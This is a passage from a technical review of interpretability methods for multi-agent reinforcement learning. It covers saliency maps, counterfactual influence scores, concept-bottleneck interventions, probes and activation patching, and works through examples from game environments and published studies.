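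A more recent experiment is similar, though not a replication. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025, *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*) trained two agents to reach different goals on a 6 × 6 grid while exchanging one-bit messages. One agent moved up 13.54% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.53% of the time after a 1. The researchers interpret this difference as evidence of influence, but both agents could see the whole grid, so their positions could also explain it.

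Hill and colleagues then set every message to 0. Success fell from 89.4% to 88.6%, and from 31.89% to 30.26% when the agents could see only nearby cells. They conclude that the agents were using the messages. However, the drops are small and reported without error margins, and Lowe and colleagues had warned that unfamiliar input can harm a network even when the messages carry nothing useful. A nearly unchanged success rate also does not show that the listener ignored the messages, since it might have taken a different route to the same goal. Flipping the bit in an otherwise identical situation and comparing the listener's action probabilities would show directly whether the listener responds to the message.

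Hill and colleagues found stronger evidence on a larger grid that the channel helps. With a limited view on a 10 × 10 grid, agents trained with the channel succeeded 30.8% of the time, and agents trained without it never succeeded. Lowe and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for measuring what communication adds, because neither group meets unfamiliar input. The comparison still doesn't show which messages change which actions.

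### Heat maps over the other player

A saliency map colours the parts of a network's input according to how much they matter to its output. Some methods compute how fast the action scores change as each pixel changes, while others blur a small patch or mask a whole object and run the network again. Attention maps show the weights the network computes when it combines parts of its input. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that saliency maps were the most common way of explaining actions in the 54 works it covers.

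Blurring a patch is an intervention, so these maps aren't purely correlational, but they show only that some pixels affect the output. An observer who sees a bright patch over another player may conclude that the agent is avoiding that player, but the map doesn't show this. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 11 papers and collected 46 claims based on such maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

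Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations. They trained agents on two Atari games, *Breakout* and *Amidar*, using versions that let them edit the underlying game state. The game then drew the edited scene, so the network received a normal image instead of a blurred one.

In *Breakout*, players bounce a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The map was bright around a gap in the wall, which fitted a popular belief that agents learn to aim at such gaps. If they do, the bright area should move with the gap. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the brightness around the gap changed considerably, depending on where the gap was on the screen.

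Of the three tests, *Amidar* is the closest to the subject here because it has enemies to avoid. Enemies near the player seemed brighter on the map, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice nearby danger. Over 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness ranged from −0.298 to 0.119 across the five enemies. For one enemy it was −0.275 with a very small p-value, so an analyst looking only at that enemy might have accepted the idea. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, that enemy's correlation shrank to −0.028, and none of the five correlations was distinguishable from zero.

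The agent may still have responded to nearby enemies, because the experiment measured the brightness of the map, and an agent could dodge an enemy without the map getting brighter. The remaining test, also in *Amidar*, shows that behaviour can change without a matching change in the map. The researchers altered the on-screen score in four ways. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the brightness of the score in the map stayed almost the same.

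These experiments used one type of agent and two old games, and the enemies weren't learned agents. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives a later example from *Pong*, in which the agent easily beat its opponent. Maps marked the ball and both paddles as important, as if the agent were aiming the ball past the opponent. When the researchers hid the opponent, however, the agent could no longer return the ball. The maps correctly marked the opponent as important, but the aiming explanation was wrong. The opponent's paddle tends to follow the ball, so the agent may have been using the paddle to judge where the ball was. Part of the failure could also have occurred because a screen with only one paddle is unlike anything in training.

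Attention weights in language models have a similar problem. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how Jain and Wallace (2019) found very different attention patterns that gave identical predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing words with high attention often changed little, while removing words with low attention sometimes changed a lot.

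There is still no general way to check whether a saliency map of a trained agent is correct. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) presents copies of the Atari console in which an analyst can trace how every byte and input affects the picture. The copies match the reference emulator exactly on 64 games. Researchers can therefore compare a map of the console's workings with a known answer. A method that fails this test would be hard to trust on an agent, though passing it would not show that the method is right about a learned policy.

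### Using correlation to choose tests

Correlational measures can be computed from the existing log, without new runs. This makes them useful for choosing which pairs of agents to test first by intervention. A group of 10 agents has 90 ordered pairs, and testing every pair in every situation would take a long time. An investigator can compute mutual information for all 90, holding any recorded common causes fixed, and begin with the pairs that have the highest values.

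Low values need more care because they don't rule out a causal effect. Atrey and colleagues suggest that a lack of correlation can be strong evidence against one, and it often is. But in the game with changing payoffs, instantaneous coordination was 0 bits for a player whose every move depended on the announcement. Splitting the log by situation before discarding a pair reduces the risk of missing such an effect.

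The log can also help an investigator choose when to intervene. Jaques and colleagues found that an agent's influence was above its own average in less than 10% of time steps, and that instantaneous coordination was high only during those steps. Testing steps at random would mostly miss them, so an investigator could look first at situations where the responding agent's next action depends most on what the other agent has just done.

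Steps where the other agent does something unusual are especially useful. In the light example, the leader obeys the light in 900 of the 1,000 rounds. A follower that copies the light and one that copies the leader would behave identically in those rounds if they had the same error rate. In the 100 rounds where the leader disobeys the light, follower 1 never goes the same way as the leader, and follower 2 does about 90 times.

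Investigators can use saliency maps to help choose what to change. If a map is bright over the partner's hands when the dish carrier sets off, an investigator might guess that the carrier is responding to the onion its partner is holding. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such a guess so that an experiment could refute it. Here, the investigator could predict that removing the onion, with the pot and everything else unchanged, makes the dish carrier less likely to turn to the dishes.

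## Changing the other agent's action in the policy's input

The quickest way to test whether an agent responds to a partner's action is to change that action in the agent's input and run its network again. The game doesn't change, so the test measures only the agent's direct response.

### Running the test

Suppose the dish carrier, B, receives its partner A's last action as part of its input. At step 40, A dropped an onion and B turned to the dishes. To find out whether B was responding to the drop, an investigator can:

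1. Replay the episode to the moment before B's network reads its input, and save B's observation and recurrent state.
2. Replace A's action in the input with one of the alternatives, leaving everything else as it was.
3. Run the network once and record the probabilities of B's six actions.
4. Restore the saved recurrent state and repeat with the next alternative.
5. Compare the probabilities for A's real action with those for the reference.

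The reset in the fourth step is easy to forget, but without it each run would start with the memory of the previous one. The alternatives should also be moves that the game allows at that moment, as they are in *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Six runs give B's exact probabilities, so the results for a single situation have no sampling error.

The test only works if B chooses after A. In the basic version used by Jaques and colleagues, A moves first within each time step and B sees that move before choosing its own. Two agents can't each move before the other, so the researchers divided the agents into those that influence and those that respond. In their later experiments, an action at one step could affect the others' actions at the next, so every agent could influence every other.

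B's input must also show the action. Jaques and colleagues gave B the other agents' actions as a separate input, even when those agents were out of sight. Many agents receive only a picture of the scene, where a move appears as a change in someone's position. Even with a separate input, changing the action alone can create a situation that never occurs in play, such as one where A has just dropped an onion but is still holding it.

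Finally, B's memory has to stay fixed, as in the earlier example of a light that flashes only once. Otherwise, B could seem to respond to A when it was only remembering the light.

### The influence score

Jaques and colleagues turned the comparison into a single number. Let z stand for everything relevant in the situation, including what both agents observe and remember. A takes action a with probability π_A(a | z), and B then takes action b with probability π_B(b | a, z). Averaging B's policy over everything A might have done gives

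π̄_B(b | z) = Σ π_A(a′ | z) π_B(b | a′, z),

where the sum runs over A's possible actions a′. These are the probabilities someone would assign to B's actions if they knew the situation but not A's move. The influence of A's real action a is the KL divergence of B's policy from this average:

c(a) = D( π_B(· | a, z) ‖ π̄_B(· | z) ).

When several agents might respond, A's reward adds up the scores for all of them.

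The average score is a familiar quantity. If we weight each c(a) by how likely A is to take that action, we get

Σ π_A(a | z) c(a) = Σ π_A(a | z) π_B(b | a, z) log₂ [ π_B(b | a, z) / π̄_B(b | z) ],

where the sum on the right runs over both agents' actions. The product in front of the logarithm is the joint probability p(a, b | z). Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by π_A(a | z) turns the right-hand side into

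Σ p(a, b | z) log₂ [ p(a, b | z) / ( π_A(a | z) π̄_B(b | z) ) ] = I(A; B | z).

This average is the conditional mutual information between the two actions. Since z contains everything both agents respond to, A's action varies only because of its own random draw, so the average measures an effect of A on B.

Unlike mutual information, c(a) has a direction and belongs to one particular action. Jaques and colleagues used c(a) as the reward because they expected it to help A learn which of its actions had influence. They describe it as a counterfactual because it concerns one recorded situation. Computing it doesn't require inferring hidden background factors, since the researchers can store every input to the network.

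### How the reference changes the score

In the light example, follower 1 copies the light and follower 2 copies the leader with 90% accuracy. In a round where the light shows right and the leader goes right, follower 1 would go right whatever the leader did, so its policy is the same as its average and it scores 0 bits.

Follower 2 goes right with probability 0.9, but this would have been 0.1 if the leader had gone left. Averaged over the leader's usual moves under this light, the probability is 0.82, as we found from the log. Follower 2's score is

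0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.82) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.18) = 0.036 bits.

This score is very low because the leader made its usual move, even though follower 2 copies nine moves out of ten. If the leader had gone left under the same light, follower 2 would have scored 1.786 bits. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.036 + 0.1 × 1.786 = 0.211 bits, which equals the conditional mutual information we computed from the log.

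The score c(a) also has an upper limit of log₂[1/π_A(a | z)], because the average includes A's real action. When the leader makes a move that it chooses 90% of the time, even a perfect copier scores only 0.152 bits.

Other references give very different scores for the same round:

| Reference for the leader's move | Follower 2's reference probability of going right | Follower 1's score | Follower 2's score |
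|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's usual mix under this light | 0.82 | 0 bits | 0.036 bits |
| Left and right equally often | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Only the move the leader didn't make | 0.10 | 0 bits | 2.536 bits |

Researchers have used all three kinds of reference. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) scores messages between agents by averaging over every possible message except the one sent. With two possible moves, this is the last row of the table. The score has no upper limit and would be infinite for an agent that copied the other perfectly.

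The reference does not affect whether there is any influence. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for an agent's effect on objects around it, and the same reasoning applies to B's policy. If B's probabilities differ between two of A's actions, the average score is above zero for every mix that gives each action some probability; otherwise it is zero for every mix.

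Seitzer and colleagues used a uniform mix, partly because their data came from many versions of a policy, so there was no single usual mix. They also discuss an earlier measure of causal strength by Janzing and colleagues, which weights each action by how often it occurs across all situations. The leader goes left and right equally often overall, so that mix would also give 0.531 bits. A uniform mix makes scores easier to compare between situations, but it may give B's network moves that never appeared in its training.

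An investigator should therefore report the reference along with the score, and preferably the follower's action probabilities too. A statement like "Follower 2 goes right 90% of the time if the leader goes right and 10% if it goes left" doesn't depend on a reference, and it shows which way the follower's behaviour changed, while a KL divergence gives only the size of the change.

### Apples, a locked box and messages

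Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games about collecting apples. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and agents can't pick apples while cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so picking them too quickly ruins the supply. Each influencing agent's reward was a weighted sum of its reward from the game and its influence on others.

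In both games, groups with the influence reward eventually earned more in total than groups without it. They also did better than a control group whose agents could see each other's actions but got no reward for influence, so seeing those actions alone does not explain the gain.

The researchers then looked through episodes from their best-performing groups. In one *Cleanup* group, only one agent, shown in purple, had trained with the influence reward. The other agents wandered while waiting for apples, but the purple agent moved only to go after one. At one moment of high influence, it moved towards an apple that a yellow agent couldn't see, and the yellow agent's action probabilities changed. At another, it stayed away from the apple patch, which indicated to an agent cleaning the river that no apples had grown.

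Jaques and colleagues conclude that the purple agent had learned to signal whether there were apples. The score partly supports this, since the yellow agent's policy depended on the purple agent's move. To show that the yellow agent treated the move as a sign of an apple, one would also want evidence that the move made the yellow agent more likely to head in that direction in many similar situations.

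They also built a game in which they knew where the influence should be. One agent starts locked in a box, and the other can either open it or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Once training had settled, ordinary agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. In one example, the agent opened the box at the second step, and its influence score rose sharply then.

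In a further experiment, agents could send each other messages, and the researchers scored each message by how much it changed another agent's next action. The score was above its average in less than 10% of time steps. They suggest that listeners respond only when a message is useful to them. An explanation should therefore report how the scores are spread over time as well as their average.

Agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more reward. Across 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds, the correlation between the two was 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages carried useful information. Each influence score comes from an intervention, but the link with reward is only a correlation. Some training settings may produce better agents, which both respond more to messages and collect more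 apples. Blocking the messages and measuring the change in reward would be a better test of whether the messages were useful.

### Using a training reward as an explanation

Jaques and colleagues designed the score to help agents learn. A training reward can work even if it is noisy or on an odd scale, as long as it changes the agents' behavior in a useful direction. Errors matter more in an explanation because it makes a claim about particular agents.

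In the experiments, training worked about equally well with several ways of comparing the two policies. The best basic runs used Jensen–Shannon divergence in *Cleanup* and pointwise mutual information in *Harvest*, rather than KL divergence. Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit, while pointwise mutual information is computed only for the action B actually took. For follower 2 in our example round, Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.010 bits. Pointwise mutual information is 0.134 bits if the follower goes right and −0.848 bits if it goes left. Someone reading an explanation would therefore need to know which measure produced the number.

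Training with the influence reward also changes the agents being measured. If A was trained to maximise its influence, a high score shows that training succeeded, but it is weak evidence of how much agents influence each other without that reward. To explain ordinary agents, the investigator should train them without the reward, freeze their policies and then compute the score. The investigator should also keep the score for each pair separate, because the training reward adds the scores together, and the total doesn't show which agent responded.

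### When B's network isn't available

The calculation so far requires access to B's policy. To avoid this, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a *model of other agents*, an extra part of its network that predicts the others' next actions from their previous actions and the agent's own view of the game. The model learns from the others' observed actions. A can then try alternative actions in the model and compute its own influence score. An investigator who has only recordings of play could train a similar model as a stand-in for B.

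The model predicts B's action one step after A's, so the score can include B's response to changes that A's move made in the game. If A shuts a door right in front of B, the model may predict that B will turn back, and the score will count this as influence. B's direct response to A's action, with B's view of the door held fixed, could still be zero.

The model also has to account for whatever else B responds to, or it can predict B well and still get the influence wrong. Suppose we train a model of follower 1 on the leader's moves but leave out the light. The model learns the 90% and 10% rates in the log, which are correct for recorded play. But if we use it to compute the influence score with the leader's overall mix of moves, we get 0.531 bits, while the follower's true score is 0.

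Adding the light to the model fixes this if the leader disobeys it often enough in the log. Seitzer and colleagues warn against querying a model about actions missing from its training data, and suggest having the agent act at random some of the time during data collection. Training only on those random actions would reduce bias further, but they got better models by using all the data.

Errors in the model also tend to make A appear to influence B when it doesn't. KL divergence can't be negative, so if B ignores A, any mistaken difference in the model's predictions pushes the score above zero. A small positive score from a learned model is therefore weak evidence that B responds to A. An investigator can check for this error by running the same procedure on a simulated agent known to ignore A.

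Jaques and colleagues expected the estimates to be noisy, so they gave the influence reward only when the other agent was in view, where the model's predictions were more accurate. They note that this might encourage agents to stay close together. Agents trained this way still earned more than agents that had the same model but no influence reward. This result shows that the estimates were useful for training, but not how accurate they were.

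Seitzer and colleagues did check their scores against a known answer, though for objects instead of other agents. In a simulated robot task, they used the arm's range of movement to determine when it could affect an object. Their score, computed from a learned model, ranked a step with influence above a step without it about 97% of the time. A method based on a network's attention weights did so 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

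### Many neighbours

In a battle with hundreds of agents, B can't take every other agent's action as a separate input. A common solution is to give B the average action of its neighbours. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses interventions to decide which neighbours should get more weight in that average.

Let T_k be the effect described earlier, the KL divergence that results from putting neighbour k's action in place of the whole average. The neighbour's weight is then

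w_k = (T_k + ε) / Σ (T_j + ε),

where the sum runs over all neighbours j and ε is a small constant that stops the weights from becoming too uneven. B then acts on the weighted average.

The researchers trained teams of 64 agents to fight each other and tested them, without further training, in battles with up to 400 a side. The teams won nearly every battle against teams that used a plain average and had trained at 100 a side, and 32% of battles against those trained at 400. With 64 a side, they also beat teams that weighted neighbours by attention. Replacing the causal effects with random numbers made the method worse than a plain average, so the gain came from the causal effects. In one example, the causal method gave high weights to agents fighting on the front line, while attention gave them to agents close by.

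However, T_k can mislead as an explanation because it compares the real situation with one in which every neighbour acts like k, rather than one in which only k acts differently. Suppose B retreats because all its neighbours attack. The average action is already "attack", so replacing it with any neighbour's action changes nothing, and every neighbour scores zero. If three neighbours attack and one retreats, substituting the retreating neighbour's action changes the average most, so that neighbour may get the highest score simply because its action is unusual.

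To explain B's response to one neighbour, an investigator could change only that neighbour's action and recompute the average. With 20 neighbours, each would account for only a twentieth of the average, so most effects would probably be small. The investigator would also need to run the test on the policy that B finally uses, because the published method measures effects under the plain average, but B acts on the weighted one.

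### Effects that take longer than one step

The original score covers only B's next action. In the corridor where A shuts a door out of B's sight, the score is 0 at the first step, even though B later has to turn back. The score also holds B's memory fixed, so it leaves out anything B has already learned from A's earlier moves.

Yu and colleagues prove that a one-step measure can miss delayed effects entirely, and propose a multi-step measure. They replace A's action once, then use a learned model of the game to predict the next few steps, with all agents following their usual policies. The score is the average difference in the other agents' predicted states, such as their position or health. It is closer to a total effect than to a direct response, because A's action can affect the others through the environment.

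A model's errors get worse the further ahead it predicts. In battles from the video game *StarCraft II*, Yu and colleagues tested how well the model's predictions separated actions with large effects from actions with small ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.90 at three steps ahead but 0.49 at ten. The model was also less accurate after a replaced action than during ordinary play, and the gap grew with the number of steps.

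The teams' results followed a similar pattern. They won 82.5% of battles when the influence reward extended one step ahead and 88.8% with three steps. With ten steps they won only 68.2%, less than the 75.6% won by teams with no influence reward.

Other methods measure a different effect. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) measures how much B's next state depends on A's action, averaged over a uniform mix of actions. The result describes what A could do to B in a situation, whatever A actually does, so a robot right next to another can score highly even while moving away from it. Replacing the uniform mix with actions from past training data lowered the agents' reward.

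*Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Lee and Han, 2025) measures an agent's influence on a part of the game, such as the position of a box that two agents have to push together. It compares how much that part changes after the agent's real action with how much it would change on average if the agent acted at random, and adds up the results over time. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same comparison, but replaces the random actions with actions drawn from the agent's current policy. Both measures can show that an agent is moving a box more than usual, but not whether its partner is responding.

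The choice of outcome also matters for teams of language models. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) measures one model's influence on another's full response, on its final answer, or on whether that answer earns a reward. The reward depends only on the answer, and the answer only on the response, so influence can't increase from response to answer or from answer to reward. A message that makes the second model reach the same answer by a different route influences the response but not the answer or the reward.

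### Influence that does harm

A high score doesn't mean agents are cooperating, because an agent that blocks its partner's path may influence the partner more than one that steps aside. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also notes that their reward counts influence whether or not it benefits anyone.

Jaques and colleagues argue that messages are safer because B can ignore a message that doesn't help it earn reward. They add that this may depend on the agents meeting repeatedly, since an agent that sends false messages would then gradually lose its influence.

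To discourage harmful influence, Yu and colleagues reduce the reward for influence when the team seems to be doing worse than expected. In a game where predators chase prey, removing this adjustment lowered the team's return from 57.6 to 47.3. But the adjustment depends on how the whole team is doing at that moment, so A may still receive a large reward if it gets in B's way while a third agent catches the prey.

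*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead measures how much an agent's action increases the certainty of the other agents' decisions, using a method for dividing credit among agents. An action can increase this certainty by helping a partner, but also by leaving it only one option.

Kölle and colleagues propose a measure that can distinguish help from harm, at least from B's point of view. Many agents learn to estimate how much reward they can expect from their current situation. The measure is B's estimate given A's real message, minus the average estimate over the alternative messages. A positive result means that B expects more reward because of the message, and a negative result means that it expects less. But if B has learned to trust a misleading message, the result will be positive even when following the message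 reduces B's reward.

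## Changing what the agent observes or represents about others

An agent's behaviour can depend on where its partner is, what the partner carries or how fast it works, as well as on the partner's last move. An investigator can test for this by hiding or replacing the partner in the agent's observation, by overwriting a named estimate inside the network, such as "my partner is facing south", or by editing raw activations, the unlabelled numbers that one layer passes to the next. The first method can be applied to any agent, but the second requires a network specially built to have named estimates, and for the third the investigator first has to work out what an edit means.

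### Hiding an opponent

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) hid an opponent to find out why a bizarre strategy worked. In one of their games, two simulated humanoid robots face each other. The runner wins if it crosses a finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner doesn't. Each policy receives data about its own body, including contact forces, and the positions of the other robot's joints. The researchers took a runner that had trained for at least 680 million steps, froze its policy, and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps.

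The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. The runner might have been tripping over it, or seeing it might have disrupted the runner's movements.

To separate these explanations, Gleave and colleagues masked the runner's view of the blocker. They left the runner's network unchanged but fixed its input for the blocker's position at a value typical of the start of a game. The blocker behaved as before, but the masked runner won 99% of games against it, so the blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner saw.

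Masking had the opposite effect against the ordinary blocker, whose share of wins rose from 47% to 78%. This suggests that the runner normally makes good use of the blocker's position. The runner's worse results could also mean that the network was struggling with an odd input, but the same mask did not hurt the runner against the blocker on the ground. Improvements under masking are useful evidence because confusion alone rarely makes an agent better.

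Win rates reflect the total effect of the mask, so they don't show which of the runner's movements depended on the blocker. The mask also left the contact forces in place, so the runner could still react to a blocker it bumped into. But the mask lasted for the whole game, so the runner had no earlier sighting to remember. That matters for the recurrent agents in some of the paper's other games.

### Overwriting a named estimate

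The mask removed everything about the blocker's position at once. Finding out which piece of information matters is easier if the network has a separate, labelled place for each piece. Grupen built such networks, called *concept bottleneck policies*. The first part of the network, f, turns the observation o into estimates ĉ of features that people have named. The second part chooses an action from those estimates alone:

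π(a | o) = π_act(a | ĉ), with ĉ = f(o).

In a cooking game, the estimates cover each cook's position and orientation, whether it holds a tomato, a dish or soup, and the contents and progress of the pot. Training minimises

L = L_RL + λ L_C,

where L_RL is the usual loss based on reward, L_C adds up the errors in the estimates, and λ sets how much those errors count. The simulator supplies the true values. With λ at 0.5 or below, agents earned about as much as agents trained without the concept loss. At 5 and above, reward fell to zero in every environment except the simplest kitchen.

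To test whether the policy uses estimate j, the investigator replaces ĉ_j with another value c̄_j, which can simply be zero, and lets the game continue. The effect is the difference in expected total reward:

E[Σ r, acting on ĉ_j] − E[Σ r, acting on c̄_j].

A positive result means the team earned less without the estimate. The replacement lasts for the whole episode, so the result includes all the effects of the agent's altered choices.

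An estimate's name can be misleading because the network might use small variations in its value to encode other information that has no estimate of its own. This problem is called concept leakage. Grupen tested for it by replacing every estimate with the true value from the simulator, which would remove any extra information. In a game about cleaning a river, reward fell only slightly, so there was probably little leakage.

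Other designs let some information bypass the named concepts. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained teams to play tag using estimates of concepts such as which opponent to pursue and which strategy the other team was following. Some of their policies also had a "residual" layer, which passes on unnamed information. Overwriting a concept estimate leaves this layer unchanged, so if behaviour stays the same, the policy may still have used that information through the residual. The researchers discouraged this by partly decorrelating the residual from the concepts during training, because full decorrelation made training unstable.

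Zabounidis and colleagues mainly used interventions to correct wrong estimates. These corrections helped when they moved policies from simulation to real robots, where the estimates were less accurate. Better play after a correction, like the masked runner's wins, is hard to explain as a reaction to strange input.

### Which cooks depended on each other

Grupen trained 10 concept bottleneck policies in a kitchen with tomatoes, bowls and pots on both sides, where two cooks could share the work or cook separately. Grupen then overwrote every estimate each cook made about its teammate and ran 100 episodes with each of five random seeds.

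The thesis describes two teams. In one, a cook at the bottom of the kitchen put tomatoes in the pot while its teammate carried dishes and delivered the soup. This team's reward collapsed when the cooks lost their estimates of each other. In the other team, each cook worked on its own side, and the same intervention did not reduce the reward.

The same test shows how much coordination a kitchen requires. In a layout where a divider separated the cooks and they could only pass items across it, reward fell to near zero for every policy. In layouts where passing items was efficient but optional, reward fell substantially but not to zero. The average drop was smallest in the original kitchen, because the cooks depended on each other in only some of the teams.

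Grupen next overwrote the teammate estimates one at a time in teams that had learned to coordinate. Only the estimate of the teammate's orientation mattered to reward. Overwriting the estimate of its position, or of what it was holding, had little effect. Grupen calls this curious because one would expect coordination to draw on several sources of information. One possible reason is that a cook has to face whatever it is about to use, so its orientation hints at its next action.

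Grupen then trained new policies without orientation among the concepts, and these relied mainly on whether the teammate was holding soup. Agents therefore don't have to use orientation in this kitchen. Grupen sees the reliance on a single cue as a sign of brittle, highly specialised conventions, which may help explain why such agents often fail with new partners.

### Idle cooks and flag carriers

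Overwriting an agent's estimates about itself tests whether that agent contributes to the team. A cook that has lost track of its own position and orientation can't do much useful work, so the team should earn less reward if that cook was productive. Grupen compared three teams. Reward fell sharply when both cooks contributed, fell slightly when only one was productive but the two shared a workspace, and didn't change when one cook never moved.

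Grupen reads the size of the drop as the agent's "degree of laziness". The third team is a reason for some caution, because a disoriented cook may get in its teammate's way. Part of the drop could therefore come from disruption caused by the test rather than from losing work the idle cook had been doing. Replacing the idle cook with one that stands still out of the way would help to separate these effects.

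The method can also reveal the roles agents play in a team. In a two-against-two game of capture the flag, the red team began to earn positive reward around the 55th training checkpoint. At that point, overwriting one red agent's estimates hurt the team only when those estimates were of the agent itself, the blue attacker or the red flag. The other red agent depended on its estimates of all the players and both flags. Grupen concluded that the first agent was defending and the second was attacking, and a recording of play confirmed this.

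### When rewards moved together

Grupen's most complicated case comes from *Clean Up*, a version of the apple game that Jaques and colleagues used. Grupen overwrote the agents' estimates one by one and recorded how every agent fared. The rewards of Agents 1 and 2 were correlated across these interventions. The two agents also stood still more often and ended up closer together. One could reasonably conclude that they were coordinating and needed accurate estimates of each other.

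To check, Grupen looked for interventions with similar consequences. Let x be the list of outcomes from one intervention, such as each agent's average reward, and let the columns of X hold the outcomes of all the others. The method finds weights β that minimise

‖x − Xβ‖² + α‖β‖₁.

The first term is small when the weighted outcomes of other interventions reproduce x. The second term, scaled by α, pushes most weights to zero. Each nonzero weight links two interventions in a graph.

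The graph had no links involving Agent 1's estimates about Agent 2, or Agent 2's about Agent 1. It strongly linked Agent 1's estimates of where the nearest pollution was and which way Agent 4 was facing. Recordings showed that Agent 4 regularly left the apple patch to clean the river, and apples then appeared in the area it had left. Agent 1 used both estimates to decide when to go there and eat them, which explains the link. When Grupen overwrote either estimate, Agent 1's behaviour broke down and it collided with Agent 2. The two agents' rewards moved together because of these collisions, which the test itself had caused.

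A link in the graph means that two interventions had similar outcomes, which doesn't establish that one agent depends on another. In Grupen's illustration, two agents each choose a lever. If both choose correctly, Agent 1 then picks one of two doors, and a star marks the right one. If Agent 2 chooses its lever at random, the game ends early half the time, and Agent 1 loses half a point on average. Agent 1 also loses half a point on average if it picks its door at random. The method links these two interventions, and Grupen describes Agent 1's choice of door as relying on Agent 2's lever. But Agent 1 chooses the door by the star, and Agent 2's lever only determines whether Agent 1 gets to choose.

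The average-reward graph also fits weights for dozens of interventions to just one number per agent, so a missing link is weak evidence. Grupen found the strong link again using idle time and distances between agents instead of reward, which makes that link more credible. To test whether Agent 1 ignores Agent 2, we could overwrite Agent 1's estimates about Agent 2 in single recorded situations and see whether Agent 1's action probabilities change.

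### Reading a goal out of a network

Most policies have no named estimates of facts about the partner, so researchers often look for unnamed ones by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict such a fact from the network's activations. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) did this in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* with three agents that each had to cover a different one of three landmarks. They recorded 4,000 episodes and trained probes to predict, from one agent's activations, which landmark another agent would end up at.

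Probes on the first hidden layer predicted other agents' goals correctly 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They did better than probes on the raw observations or on the second hidden layer. Because the first layer makes information about others' goals more explicit than the input does, Matiisen and colleagues conclude that agents learn to model each other's intentions.

The result shows that the network contains the information, but the rest of the network may not use it. In the earlier light example, Follower 1 copies the light and ignores the leader. Suppose its network still stores the leader's last move in a unit that has no effect on its actions. A probe would read the leader's move with 100% accuracy, but changing that unit would never change what the follower does.

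A probe can predict the leader's move from follower 1's activations even if the network stores nothing about the leader. If follower 1 sees only the light, the probe can still reach 90% accuracy, because the leader usually obeys the light. Similarly, an agent in the landmark task needs information about the others' positions to avoid collisions, and a probe could use those positions to predict where the others will end up, because an agent near a landmark often ends up there. The probes were above chance at the first step, before any agent had moved, which suggests that starting positions already partly predicted the outcome.

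Mon-Williams and colleagues provide stronger, though still indirect, evidence that agents use the information a probe can find. They trained recurrent agents that could tell a partner which task to do. A probe predicted the partner's speed at each task more accurately as an episode went on. Accuracy was much lower for agents trained without the power to assign tasks, which had less use for this information. Agents with that power also gave partners more of the work those partners were good at. These results are consistent with agents using a stored estimate of their partner, but the researchers didn't test whether changing the estimate would change the assignments.

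### Patching activations

In *activation patching*, the investigator changes what the agent represents about others by copying activations from one run of the network, the donor, into another, the recipient. The investigator then checks whether the recipient's behaviour moves towards the donor's.

Suppose a cook turns to the dishes with probability 0.2 in a certain situation if it has been working with a slow partner, and with probability 0.8 if its partner has been fast. We save its recurrent state from the run with the fast partner and insert it into the run with the slow one, leaving the current observation as it was. If the probability rises to 0.65, the patch has moved behaviour

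(0.65 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 75%

of the way to the donor's. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses a similar normalised score for the movements of a single robot, and gives the compared runs the same random noise so that chance can't account for a difference.

The recurrent state also holds other information, such as how much soup was in the pot in the donor run, and the cook might be reacting to that. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using donor and recipient inputs that differ in a controlled way, along with control patches from unrelated states. We could match the two runs on everything except the partner's speed, then repeat the patch with a donor run in which the partner was slow, as in the recipient run. That second patch should change very little. We could also patch only the part of the state from which a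 probe reads the partner's speed.

Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen would suit this test. If the agent uses its estimate of the partner, inserting a state from a run with a fast server should make it assign its current partner to serving. The researchers suggest a related experiment for future work, which would start an agent with its memory from the end of an earlier episode to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner.

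*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) summarises two tests of whether game-playing networks use the information that can be decoded from them. In the chess program Leela Chess Zero, probes could read the best move several turns ahead, and patching showed that in some positions the network needed this information to choose its current move. In the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, probes predicted a recurrent agent's actions about 50 steps in advance, and editing the same part of its state steered its behaviour.

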